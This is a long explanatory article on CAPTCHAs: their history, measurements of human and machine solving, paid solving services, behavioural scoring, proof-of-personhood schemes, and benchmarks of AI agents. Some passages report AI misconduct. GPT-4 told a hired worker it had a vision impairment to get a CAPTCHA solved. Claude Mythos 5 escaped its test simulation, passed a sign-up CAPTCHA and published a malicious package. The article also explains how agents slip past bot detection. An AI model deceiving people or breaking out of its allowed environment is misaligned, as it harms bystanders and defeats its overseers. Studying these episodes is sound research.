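Blind visitors cannot solve a picture puzzle, so Google and other providers offer a recording instead. The listener typically hears digits or words, spoken at irregular intervals over noise or distortion, and types them. In research before 2020, these audio puzzles had an average success rate of 50% and took an average of 51 seconds, compared with 93% and 9.8 seconds for visual CAPTCHAs.

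Designers of audio CAPTCHAs relied on a finding from around 2008 that people far outperformed speech recognition when noise covered the digits. But programs trained specifically on these puzzles were already catching up. *The Failure of Noise-Based Non-Continuous Audio Captchas*, a 2011 paper by Bursztein and colleagues, describes a program that passed 49% of Microsoft's audio puzzles and 45% of Yahoo's, often doing better than people, after training on 300 labelled recordings for each scheme. In 2012, other researchers reached much higher rates on Google's puzzles, but they needed gigabytes of training data.

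In 2017, Bock, Patel and Hughey's *unCaptcha* solved audio CAPTCHAs without special training. It cut each recording at the silences, sent every digit to six free speech-recognition services, and took a weighted vote of the results. These services are designed for ordinary speech and often returned a word such as "free" for "three", so the researchers added a list of sound-alikes. The system solved 85.15% of more than 450 puzzles from live websites. It took 5.42 seconds on average, less time than the recording took to play.

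Google replaced the digits with spoken phrases. According to the University of Maryland's *unCaptcha* page, an updated version of the program was then slightly more accurate than before, at around 90%. Phrases are closer to what the transcription services were built to handle, and as with distorted text, the technology was developed for useful purposes before it was used to solve CAPTCHAs.

A visitor could get through reCAPTCHA by solving only the audio puzzle. The picture grids therefore gave sites no more protection than the recordings did, because a program could choose whichever was easier.

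### How well people do

By the early 2020s researchers had published many results on machines solving CAPTCHAs but few recent measurements of people. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, presented at USENIX Security, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,400 people on Mechanical Turk, who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs in total.

To choose the puzzles, the researchers first inspected 200 popular websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them. Each participant then solved ten CAPTCHAs in random order:

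- reCAPTCHA v2 on its easiest and its most secure setting;
- hCaptcha, a rival picture puzzle, on an easy and a difficult setting;
- two games from the company Arkose Labs, one about rotating an object and one about finding the upright object;
- a slider from the company Geetest, in which the visitor drags a piece into a gap;
- distorted text in a simple, a partly masked and a moving version.

In the main study of 1,000 people, half knew it was about CAPTCHAs. The other half thought they were testing forms for creating accounts, and were shown a CAPTCHA each time they submitted one. They took 26.7% longer on average. The researchers compared the human results with the fastest published attack on each type.

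| Puzzle | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose Labs games | 18–42 | not available | not available | not available |

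Searles and colleagues concluded that bots can be faster and more accurate than people on every type of CAPTCHA for which they had figures. Some rows of the table support this less strongly. For the tick box, the accuracy figures of 71% and 85% are also the shares of participants to whom Google showed no picture puzzle, so they seem to reflect Google's judgement of the visitors rather than the visitors' skill.

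For distorted text, the researchers had no answer key, so they measured how often participants agreed with one another. Agreement was 50–84%, or 73–93% if capitalization is ignored. The programs were tested on different puzzles from the participants, and in different years. On reCAPTCHA's pictures, people and programs were nearly tied, at 81% and 85%, with similar times. On hCaptcha, the programs were clearly ahead.

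Mechanical Turk workers may also be slower than ordinary visitors. In *Dazed & Confused* (2023), people using reCAPTCHA v2 in a real setting took an average of 1.8 seconds for the tick box and 10 seconds for the pictures. They may have been faster because they were younger.

In a follow-up by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) left before the end, even though they were being paid. Those who thought they were creating accounts were more than twice as likely to leave as those who knew the purpose of the study. Searles and Tsudik (2023), in *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"*, saw only two choices for websites: make the puzzles even harder, which would burden users more without guaranteeing security, or abandon them and find another way to tell people from bots.

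### The least able visitor

A designer can make a puzzle only so hard, because the pass rates of both people and programs usually fall as difficulty rises. The designer has to stop when the least able legitimate visitors begin to fail too often, and the puzzle is useful only if programs by then pass less often than the designer can tolerate. Once programs do at least as well as those visitors at every level of difficulty, no setting works. Plesner and colleagues described an effective CAPTCHA as lying exactly on the boundary between the cleverest program and the least able person.

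Averages can hide the visitors who have the most trouble with these puzzles. The study by Searles and colleagues included only 58 people aged 60 or over among its 1,400 participants, and solving times rose by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age. It had no audio puzzles, so it provides no evidence about blind visitors. A site that set its difficulty by the 81% average on picture grids could still be turning away many people who do far worse.

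Despite this limit, a change could hurt programs much more than people. Sivakorn and colleagues drew grids over Google's pictures, which cut their program's success on 100 puzzles to 16% with one labelling system and 13% with another. They considered this a temporary defence, because programs can learn to remove the grids, and warned that it might also make the puzzles harder for people.

Programs have improved since these studies. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used free models on an ordinary laptop, with no training on CAPTCHA pictures, to pass 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. These models accept any object name, whereas the 2024 network was limited to thirteen. As in the earlier studies, much of the success came from repeated attempts and lenient marking. Under strict marking, the free models solved only 58% of the three-by-three grids and 43.5% of the sixteen-square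 puzzles, while a general AI model solved 95.5% and 50.5%. Most of the general model's errors on the sixteen-square puzzles were at the edges of objects, where people may also disagree about whether a sliver of a motorcycle counts.

In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested AI models and 63 people, 36 of them visually impaired, on seven widely used audio CAPTCHAs. On Google's, the models solved between 70% and 97% of 30 recordings, depending on the model and the instructions. Three people heard each recording, and all three got it right on the first try for only 23% of the recordings. If their mistakes were independent, one listener would pass about 62% of the time, less often than the weakest model.

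Ding and colleagues proposed a replacement that uses sine-wave speech, which reduces a voice to a few changing tones. None of the models passed, while every participant who had first heard the clean recording passed on the first try. But the researchers did not test a model trained on such sounds. Early text CAPTCHAs had also defeated off-the-shelf software, but programs trained on their particular distortions later solved them.

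*When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses sounds that people reliably mishear. The system accepts the answer a person would give and rejects the physically correct one, so a program that recognizes sounds more accurately is more likely to fail. People passed one of the two puzzles 78% of the time and the other 90%. When visitors had to pass both, the rate was 76%, so the design still rejects about one legitimate attempt in four.

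## From solving puzzles to judging the visitor, 2014 to 2026

In 2014, once its own network could read distorted text better than most people, Google began judging visitors by other evidence. Guerar and colleagues considered this the dominant approach by the time of their survey. A behavioural CAPTCHA scores how a visitor and their browser behave, with or without a puzzle.

### A score instead of an answer

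Google's "I'm not a robot" checkbox was a halfway stage between setting puzzles and judging visitors. Even a simple script can click a box, so Google uses the click only as a chance to assess the visitor, and shows a picture grid in doubtful cases. An invisible version of the same service has no checkbox and shows a grid only when the risk looks high.

In 2018 Google released reCAPTCHA v3, which dropped the puzzle altogether. It gives each session a score between 0.0 and 1.0, where a higher score means that the visitor is more likely to be a person. The website decides how to use the score. It may refuse visitors who score below a threshold, 0.5 by default, or ask them for further proof. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, offers a related service called Turnstile, which checks the browser in the background, sometimes with a box to tick, and normally sets no puzzle.

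These services would not have met the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA. Google and Cloudflare keep the details of their scoring secret, and a program that earns a high score has not solved a hard AI problem, so the win-win argument no longer applies.

Researchers can count how many distorted words people read correctly, but a site that receives a score of 0.4 never learns whether the visitor was a person. It can only choose a threshold that balances blocking people against admitting bots. Suppose that 3% of people and 80% of bots score below 0.5. A site with 100,000 human visitors a day that refuses everyone below 0.5 turns away 3,000 people and still admits one bot in five. A higher threshold would stop more bots and more people. Because the visitor has no task to perform, there is no capability gap to measure.

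Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, looked for four CAPTCHA services on the front pages of 350,174 heavily visited websites and found at least one on 35,786. reCAPTCHA v3 made up 67% of these, reCAPTCHA v2 25%, Turnstile 5% and hCaptcha 3%. The total is an undercount because sites usually put CAPTCHAs on sign-up and login pages, which the researchers did not visit. The 67% may also be too high, if sites are more willing to put an invisible check on the front page than a puzzle.

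### Paying people to solve puzzles

Another weakness of puzzles is that the person who solves one need not be the visitor. Chellapilla and colleagues had assumed in 2005 that abusers could always hire people to solve them. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied the industry that had grown up to supply these workers. They bought solutions from eight services over about five months and signed up as workers on the job sites behind two of them. Instead of solving the puzzles they received there, they sent each one back to the same service as paying customers.

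When an abuser's program reached a CAPTCHA, it sent the image to a solving service, which showed it to a worker. The worker typed the answer, and the program entered it on the website. The median wait was 14 seconds, short enough for most sites. At seven of the eight services, 86% to 89% of the answers were right.

Customers paid between $1 and $20 per 1,000 solutions. Workers had earned as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007, but by 2010 a common rate was $0.75 and some earned $0.50. At 10 to 13 seconds a puzzle, $0.75 per 1,000 comes to between 21 and 27 cents an hour if the worker never has to wait for the next puzzle. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers submitted images that asked, in fourteen languages, for the current time. Of the 1,583 replies that gave a time, 78% matched the time zone that includes China.

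Software could already solve some of these CAPTCHAs. One program read 30% of reCAPTCHA images from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, compared with 75% to 90% for people. But hiring people was cheaper. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write and succeeds 30% of the time. At $0.50 per 1,000, $10,000 would also buy 20 million human answers, so the program would have to make more than 65 million attempts to recover its cost. A site that notices the attack can change its puzzle long before then, as reCAPTCHA did. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that he had tried automated solving and found it "a big waste of time".

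Abusers' preference for human labour in 2010 was therefore poor evidence of what machines could do. A year later, Bursztein and colleagues broke thirteen of fifteen popular schemes with a single tool. A bot's success against a CAPTCHA in 2010 was also poor evidence of machine ability, because a person had probably helped it.

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs still separated people from programs, but that their practical effect was to make abuse more expensive. At $1 per 1,000 solutions, each new email account cost a spammer a tenth of a cent. By one estimate, a spam message earned a thousandth of a cent, so an account had to send about 100 messages to break even. If the site shut the account down sooner, the spammer lost money. For many small blogs, the cost of solving CAPTCHAs may have been enough on its own to make abuse pointless.

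The industry also adapted to new puzzles. Microsoft put Asirra, its cat-and-dog test, on one of its sites in December 2009, and about five weeks later a service was offering to solve it at double the usual price. The workers got 46.5% of the researchers' Asirra puzzles right, compared with the 99.6% that Asirra's designers had measured. The tasks were not quite the same, because the workers' version combined twelve photographs and the instructions into one image.

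Prices have since fallen further. Ousat and colleagues found seven services charging between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 solutions in 2026. They built their own login pages and made 100 attempts with each service on each page.

| Check on the page | What decides | Services that offered to solve it | Solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | Google's assessment, then a picture grid if needed | 7 of 7 | 100% |
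| Turnstile | Background checks on the browser | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy | A picture puzzle | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, difficult | A picture puzzle | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | A score above 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, average 23% |

Solving services did badly only against reCAPTCHA v3. According to the researchers, this is because an answer produced on someone else's computer carries little of the history Google uses to set the score. Turnstile also judges the browser, but it accepted every solution, so removing the puzzle is not enough to stop hired solvers.

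The services took from a few seconds to more than a minute and a half. Ousat and colleagues think the fastest are fully automated, while the slower ones may employ people or run real browsers. Customers send the same request in either case and cannot tell which they are paying for.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

An early version of GPT-4 used the same loophole before the model's release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that was testing the model for dangerous abilities, gave it a task that involved getting past a CAPTCHA. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with the puzzle. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was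 a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

The worker solved the puzzle, not the model. The episode is evidence that the model could enlist a person and would deceive them to finish a task. Both abilities are arguably more worrying than reading distorted letters, but CAPTCHAs are not designed to measure either.

Experiments on CAPTCHAs therefore show what machines can do only if the researchers control what produces the answer. Mori and Malik did, as did Golle, by running their own programs on saved images. Counts of bots that get through on live sites do not meet this condition, and tests of commercial AI agents may not either. Two of the hosted agents that Ousat and colleagues tested come with a separate CAPTCHA-solving system, and these two passed the picture puzzles far more reliably than agents without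 one.

Failures can mislead in the same way. One AI browser in the study did not log in to any of the pages because it declined to fill in the forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Its score of zero reflects its maker's safety policy and doesn't show whether the model could have logged in.

### ChatGPT ticks the box

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser on behalf of paying users. Some of them soon noticed that it passed CAPTCHA checks. Dexerto's *ChatGPT has officially passed the 'I Am Not a Robot' captcha test* quotes the agent's running commentary, including its statement that it would click Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box to complete the verification. The OECD's register of problems involving AI lists the episode in *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), classed as a hazard rather than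 an incident because no harm had followed.

The agent only had to find and click a labelled box, not solve a puzzle. Scripts could click boxes long before 2025. Cloudflare based its decision on background checks, which did not stop the agent's browser. The agent's success does not prove that Cloudflare mistook it for a person, because a site may also choose to admit programs it recognises.

The episode marks a change in what a bot is. The checkbox was meant to stop programs that did one thing many times for someone the site did not want, but ChatGPT agent may be booking a hotel room for a customer the hotel would welcome. Sites that once only needed to know whether a visitor was a person now also have to decide which programs to let in. Fortune (2026) reports that about a quarter of developers now design their programming interfaces mainly for AI agents, and that more than half name unauthorised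 access by agents as a security concern.

### How well the scores catch AI agents

In *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, the company Roundtable tested a range of automated agents against five systems that work without a visible puzzle: reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, Turnstile, FingerprintJS Pro and Proof of Human. It found large differences in how well the systems detected bots. Roundtable designed the test itself, and it had an obvious interest in its rivals doing badly because Proof of Human is its own product.

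In another article, *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, the company reported that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect AI agents that use real browsers, such as OpenAI's Operator, which ChatGPT agent replaced.

Ousat and colleagues, who had no competing product, found that such results depend heavily on the browser. They kept the agent and the task the same and changed only the browser. In some browsers, reCAPTCHA v3 rejected an agent all 20 times. In another, which had built up more trust with Google, the same agent got in at least 18 times out of 20, and the remaining failures were the agent's own mistakes. Turnstile responded less to the browser's history and more to how the agent's software controlled the browser. A detection rate therefore describes an agent together with its browser, so two testers can get opposite results for the same agent and check.

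These findings also affect how accurate the word "behavioural" is. According to Roundtable, Google says reCAPTCHA v3's signals include mouse movements, typing patterns and browsing history. Ousat and colleagues cite one program that learned to move a mouse well enough to earn a passing score 97.4% of the time, and another that trained on the score itself and reached 99.6%. In their own tests, however, agents without such training passed because of their browser alone.

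Movement may still be useful to other detectors. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that behavioural fingerprints (patterns in how a visitor acts on a page) are critical for reliably detecting AI agents that run in real browsers. This is compatible with the Google finding, which concerns what affected Google's score in a particular test, not what a detector could use.

Ousat and colleagues are pessimistic about checks that spare people any effort, because such checks have to rely on signals that ordinary people already give off, and abusers can acquire those signals too. In their tests, once an agent had a trusted browser, the check added no measurable cost to each attempt. But they made only twenty attempts with each combination of agent, check and browser, whereas a spammer might need thousands. Google could notice one account logging in thousands of times and withdraw its trust. It is still unknown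 whether the cost stays near zero at that scale, which matters more to a website than the success rate of a single agent.

### Asking for proof of identity

If neither puzzles nor behaviour can reliably separate people from programs, a site can ask visitors to prove what they are. By 2026 companies were trying several methods of doing this, which prove different things.

The simplest approach is for honest programs to identify themselves. In *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI signed the requests ChatGPT agent sent to his website. OpenAI holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. For each request, it uses the secret key to compute a signature over details such as the site's address and the time. The website checks the signature with the public key, and nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature. In Willison's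 example, each signature expired after an hour, so a stolen copy would soon be useless. He called this a rock-solid way to identify the agent's traffic.

Signatures let a site welcome or refuse agents that want recognition, but abusers leave them out. An unsigned visitor might be a person or a program posing as one, so the site still has to tell them apart. Fortune points out that detection systems can count only the automated traffic that declares itself or matches a known pattern.

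With device attestation, the visitor's phone or computer sends the site cryptographic evidence that it is running approved software. In the spring of 2026, Google began requiring a recent version of Google Play Services, its own background software, on Android phones used for reCAPTCHA's mobile verification. Most Android phones have it, but some people deliberately use versions of Android without Google's software. Holwerda (2026), in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, objected that a routine check on other companies' websites now pushes people towards Google's own version of Android.

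Cory Doctorow of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects on privacy grounds in *Google's new remote attestation scheme...* (2026). He points out that many people choose these independent versions to block trackers and advertising. Companies that adopt the check can therefore shut out the people who have taken the most trouble to protect their privacy. Attestation is also weak evidence that a visitor is a person, because a program can operate an approved phone. A farm of such phones costs money, so the check makes abuse more expensive, much as CAPTCHAs did in 2010.

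Google was also testing a check in which the visitor makes a gesture, such as a wave, in front of a webcam, and Google analyses the position of points on the hand (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA challenge*). The check uses 21 points, according to James (2026), *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA...*. According to that article's headline, testers beat the check with a stock photo. Visitors who cannot make the gesture get a picture or audio puzzle instead. People without a webcam or the use of their hands need this alternative, but a program can also ask for the easier puzzle.

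Personhood credentials are the most ambitious proposal. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, define one as a digital credential that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a person without revealing anything else. They set two requirements:

- **A limit on credentials.** Each issuer gives at most one to any eligible person.
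- **Pseudonyms that nobody can link.** The holder has a different pseudonym on each service, and neither the issuer nor the services can connect them, even if they work together.

An issuer might be a government that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. It checks each person once, for example by meeting them or examining a document, and the person stores the credential on a phone. When the person signs up for a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The forum learns that the visitor holds a valid credential and receives a pseudonym that stays the same whenever that person returns. It can therefore limit each person to one account and keep out anyone it has banned, without knowing who they are.

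The limit would reduce the number of accounts a hired worker can open. At 12 seconds a puzzle, one worker can solve 2,400 CAPTCHAs in an eight-hour day, enough to open 2,400 accounts if every answer is right. The same worker has only one credential from a given issuer and can open only one account on the forum with it. An abuser who wants 2,400 accounts would have to buy or borrow credentials from 2,400 people. Some people would sell theirs, and a holder could also give the credential to an AI agent. The credential is therefore evidence that a person is behind an account, but not that the person is operating it.

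Adler and colleagues base the proposal on two things they say AI cannot do: pass as a person offline and get round the best cryptography. The proposal therefore still relies on a gap between people and machines, though not on any human mental skill. The offline gap depends on what robots can do and on how careful the issuer is. The cryptography depends on mathematical problems that nobody knew how to solve efficiently in 2024, and an advance by a person or a program could force issuers to replace it.

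They also discuss the proposal's dangers. People who cannot get a credential could lose access to services that demand one, and people who doubt the promise of anonymity may stop speaking freely. Issuers and large websites could gain power over who takes part online. Having several issuers that check people in different ways would reduce that power, but someone with credentials from three of them could open three accounts on any site that accepts all three. Adler and colleagues think that without such credentials, institutions under pressure from AI-driven fraud will probably demand legal identification and record everything each person does, which would be worse.

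While that debate continues, World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is issuing credentials to people after scanning their irises. In October 2026 it launched tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). The tools combine a check that a live person is present, a cryptographic credential and a way of verifying AI agents.

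## General AI agents at ordinary CAPTCHAs, 2023 to 2026

Most programs that beat CAPTCHAs in the 2000s and 2010s, such as Golle's, which told cats from dogs, could solve only one kind of puzzle. A site could therefore gain some time by changing its puzzle, until somebody wrote or trained a new program.

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, could remove that delay, because anyone can give one a new puzzle and ask for the answer. Getting through a live page also requires clicking or typing, so developers turn the model into an agent that looks at the screen, acts, and looks again. The software around the model, called its harness, controls what input the model receives, what actions it can take and what information it keeps between steps. In early 2023 GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA by hiring a person. By 2025 researchers were testing whether agents could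 solve the puzzles themselves.

A success by a general agent is better evidence of general ability than a success by a purpose-built program, because nobody has prepared the agent for that puzzle. A failure is harder to interpret, because an agent can go wrong in more ways. Suppose a puzzle shows a crowded scene and asks the visitor to click a duck, an umbrella, a key and a tree in that order. The agent has to:

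1. see the icons clearly enough to tell them from look-alikes;
2. understand that the order matters;
3. place each click on its target, which means turning "the duck near the top" into a position on the screen;
4. keep track of what it has already clicked and whether the page has changed;
5. finish before the challenge expires.

Golle's program needed only the first of these abilities because it labeled saved photographs. Three benchmarks published in 2025 and 2026 tested different abilities from the list, and their results disagree about where agents fail.

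### Twenty kinds of puzzle in a browser

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) presented 225 puzzles of twenty types, inspired by commercial services such as reCAPTCHA and Arkose Labs. It left out distorted text and plain picture classification because simple programs could already solve those. This is adversarial selection, so scores on the remaining puzzles are weak evidence about CAPTCHAs in general.

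Luo and colleagues also measured how many steps each puzzle takes. A step is a single act of looking, deciding or moving, taken from a checklist, and a puzzle's "reasoning depth" is the smallest number of steps that solves it. Clicking a fox among other animals has a depth of two, one step to find it and one to click. People solved a sample of the puzzles while describing their steps aloud, and the average depth was 2.94. For a puzzle about clicking icons in order, a person listed three steps and OpenAI's o3 model listed five, because it included memorising the order and checking the page after each click as separate steps. This shows how o3 describes the task, which may differ from how it carries it out, though Luo and colleagues took it as a sign that models overthink.

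People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. Of the nine models, all using the same browser software, o3 did best with 40.0%, followed by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 25.0% each. The other six scored between 5% and 20%.

These scores are based on few puzzles. Each agent was tested once on each puzzle type, and nearly all the scores are multiples of 5%, so o3's 40% probably means it solved 8 puzzles out of 20. If so, its true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Even the top of that range is more than 30 percentage points below the human score, so the gap between o3 and humans was real.

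Small differences in reliability at each step could produce a gap this wide. If a puzzle takes 2.94 steps and each step is equally likely to succeed, the agent's 40% pass rate corresponds to 73% reliability per step and the human's 93.3% pass rate to 98%. At those rates, the agent would pass a six-step puzzle about 15% of the time and the human about 87%.

All nine agents solved the puzzle about picking out an animal, but nine of the twenty puzzle types went unsolved by any agent, including sliding a piece into place, putting a dot at the end of a path and clicking icons in order. (The paper's text and results table disagree about two other types, and these counts follow the table.) In the dot puzzle, o3 worked out that the dot belonged at the end of the path but kept clicking near the centre of the picture. In the sliding puzzle, it understood the goal but could not work out and perform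 the exact movement. It also sometimes chose a bad strategy, relying on image file names instead of looking at the images. Luo and colleagues did not count how often each kind of failure occurred, but the types that no agent solved suggest that exact placement was the most common obstacle.

Agents were also expensive. Running o3 through the full sequence cost $66.40, or $8.30 per solution if it solved eight puzzles. The most expensive solving service that Ousat and colleagues tested in 2026 charged half a cent per solution. An abuser in 2025 therefore had no reason to use such an agent, however well it performed.

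### Still pictures and no mouse

*CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) collected 61,464 CAPTCHAs of 25 kinds from 31 vendors and showed the images to eleven vision-language models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025. The models did not have to use a mouse. For a slider, a model only had to say where the slider should go. The test therefore measured seeing and understanding, but not exact placement, keeping track of changes or working within time limits.

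The models still did badly. With each kind of puzzle counted equally, they averaged 33% accuracy, compared with 96% for people. Models read printed words correctly 84% of the time and mixed letters and digits 57% of the time, compared with 87% for people. They did worst where the answer depended on the exact arrangement of several pieces, solving 1% of jigsaws, 2% of puzzles that required lining up three matching tiles and 6% of those that required completing a row of five on a small board. On Google's sixteen-square grids, almost all the models answered as if there were nine squares. Zhang and Zhou suspect that the models had seen mostly nine-square grids in training.

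Some models had treated the written instruction as part of the picture, so the researchers separated the two, added a prompt to look again before answering, and retested the same models on the same puzzles. The average score rose from 33% to 47%, and the score on sliders rose from 10.8% to 80.3%. Most of the original failure on sliders therefore came from how the task was presented. Jigsaws improved only to 12% and three-tile puzzles only to 8%, which is better evidence of a weakness in visual perception.

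The 80.3% measures how often the model's description matched the labelled answer, and a description can be right without being exact enough to guide a drag. Most scores for individual models are multiples of 1/21, 1/23 or 1/38, which suggests that each model answered only 20 to 40 puzzles of most kinds, despite the size of the collection. The averages across eleven models are therefore more reliable than a comparison between any two models.

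### Clutter, harder versions and a record of the moves

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), put the mouse back. In June 2026 they reported on eight agents that solved ten types of puzzle on simulated web pages. They varied one condition at a time:

- **Clutter.** The puzzle sat in an ordinary-looking page with background content and decoy buttons.
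- **Difficulty.** Five types had a harder version, for example a slider with a smaller handle and less room for error.
- **Trace.** For eight types, a right answer counted only if the recorded actions could have produced it. A drag had to show continuous movement, for instance, and a rearranged board had to show only legal moves.

The table gives success rates in per cent. For the harder versions and the trace condition, it compares each model's score with that model's score on the same puzzle types under normal conditions.

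| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Normal, then hard (5 types) | Answer alone, then with trace (8 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 97.8, then 62.0 | 88.0, then 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 73.7, then 24.0 | 71.3, then 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 79.2, then 37.0 | 65.8, then 26.3 |
| Average of all eight | 46.7 | 42.0 | 45.3, then 19.0 | 41.1, then 14.7 |

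Clutter hurt performance the least. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher overall on cluttered pages, and its score on sliders rose from 69% to 100%. Decoy buttons are very unlikely to have helped it, so some of the smaller differences in the table are probably due to chance or differences between test batches.

Every strong model did worse on the harder versions, and sliders show why. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of normal sliders and none of the hard ones, which set the same task but required a more exact movement. Its drags on the normal sliders were evidently imprecise but close enough to pass.

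On clean pages, the most common failure varied with the model's ability. Weaker models misread distorted text or picked the wrong category of picture. Mid-level models often identified the right target but clicked or dragged to the wrong place. The strongest models failed mainly when they had to act in order or restore a picture over several moves, both of which required remembering what they had already done. On average, the eight models succeeded 85% of the time at reading text, 25% at putting swapped tiles back and 21% at clicking icons in order.

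Agents had become better at exact placement since Open CaptchaWorld, at least on pages that tolerated some error. No agent solved the sliding puzzle in 2025, but in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, solved 98% of the normal sliders. Agents improved less at clicking icons in order. All nine agents failed at this in 2025, and Opus 4.6 solved 56%. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different puzzles.

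Scores fell most under the trace condition, and these falls are the hardest to interpret. Opus 4.6 dropped from 98% to 10% on sliders and from 97% to zero on restoring tiles. Song and colleagues conclude that agents can reach plausible answers without a valid process behind them. But a drag could be rejected because the pointer seemed to jump, which may depend on how the harness carries out the model's instruction. The model may have chosen the right movement and failed the check because of how the software performed it. Trace checks resemble methods that detect agents by their behaviour, so a low score can reflect unusual mouse movement as well as a lack of skill.

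HLL also has no human score, so it can't be used to calculate a capability gap or to tell how many people's drags the trace rules would reject. Opus 4.6 scored 90% on clean pages, above the 71% to 81% that Searles and colleagues measured for people on hCaptcha's picture puzzles, but those were live puzzles of a different kind. The agents had up to twenty minutes for each puzzle, so HLL hardly tested whether they could finish in time.

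### Two reports from September 2026

Time mattered a great deal when an agent met a real CAPTCHA. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a fictional company inside a simulation, but a setup mistake had left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic, the model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. This required an account, and signing up involved a CAPTCHA.

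The transcript of the model's reasoning and actions is 1,022 pages long. Hundreds of those pages deal with the checks on the sign-up page, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The model read a string of distorted characters correctly but struggled with hCaptcha, which asked it to find the odd one out among pictures of animals. It compared two almost identical crocodiles at length, then frogs, and looked for the outline of a cat among gorillas. Even after it learned to choose correctly, it kept failing because it reasoned for more than two minutes and the challenge expired. People in the study by Searles and colleagues took 18 to 32 seconds on hCaptcha's puzzles.

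The model also lost track of the page. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news account in which the model did not detect that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window and speculated that the test might be "broken by design". *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which the model read the distorted characters and returned to the sign-up form, then found that the hCaptcha check had never registered as complete.

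Eventually the model made its decisions faster, passed the check and registered. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. Anthropic reports that the runs it examined each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and that Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to upload the package, including a long search for an email address and a phone number it could use. The CAPTCHA therefore only slowed the attack, and a delay like that would matter more to a spammer who needs thousands of accounts than to an attacker who needs one.

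Around the same time, according to reports Schneier mentions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal in which each level is a parody or variation of a CAPTCHA. Schneier's readers describe having to pick out squares with vegetables, play noughts and crosses, craft a diamond pickaxe, find Waldo in a crowd and park a car. Some of these are hard for people. One reader could not get past the vegetables on level 4, and another had to look up help for noughts and crosses.

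Schneier compared the two reports and wrote that it was hard to know what to believe. The reports are compatible, because their tasks differed in several ways that had already affected results in the benchmarks.

The evidence is most direct for time limits. InternetUA reports that the same model failed and then passed on the same site, and attributes the success to faster decisions. By then the model could evidently see well enough to answer. The game seems to have been less strict, since a wrong answer did not end the attempt. One of Schneier's readers worked out by trial and error which vegetables it accepted.

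Small visual differences probably made the time limit harder to meet. A player who lines up three noughts can see that the game is won, but a visitor comparing two nearly identical crocodiles can't tell whether an answer is right until after submitting it. Mythos 5 repeatedly went over the same pictures and rechecked its conclusions, which took time and may not have added any information. A person would probably glance, guess and try again if wrong, which is a better strategy when time is short and mistakes have minor consequences.

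The harness may explain the missed window and the unfinished form. Mythos 5 reached the internet through credentials it found inside a hacking exercise, and software meant for that exercise may not have been good at reporting what was happening in a browser. Schneier does not describe the software that Astra used or how many attempts it made. In CAPTURE, changing only the form of the input raised the average on sliders by about 70 percentage points, so the software around a model can matter a lot.

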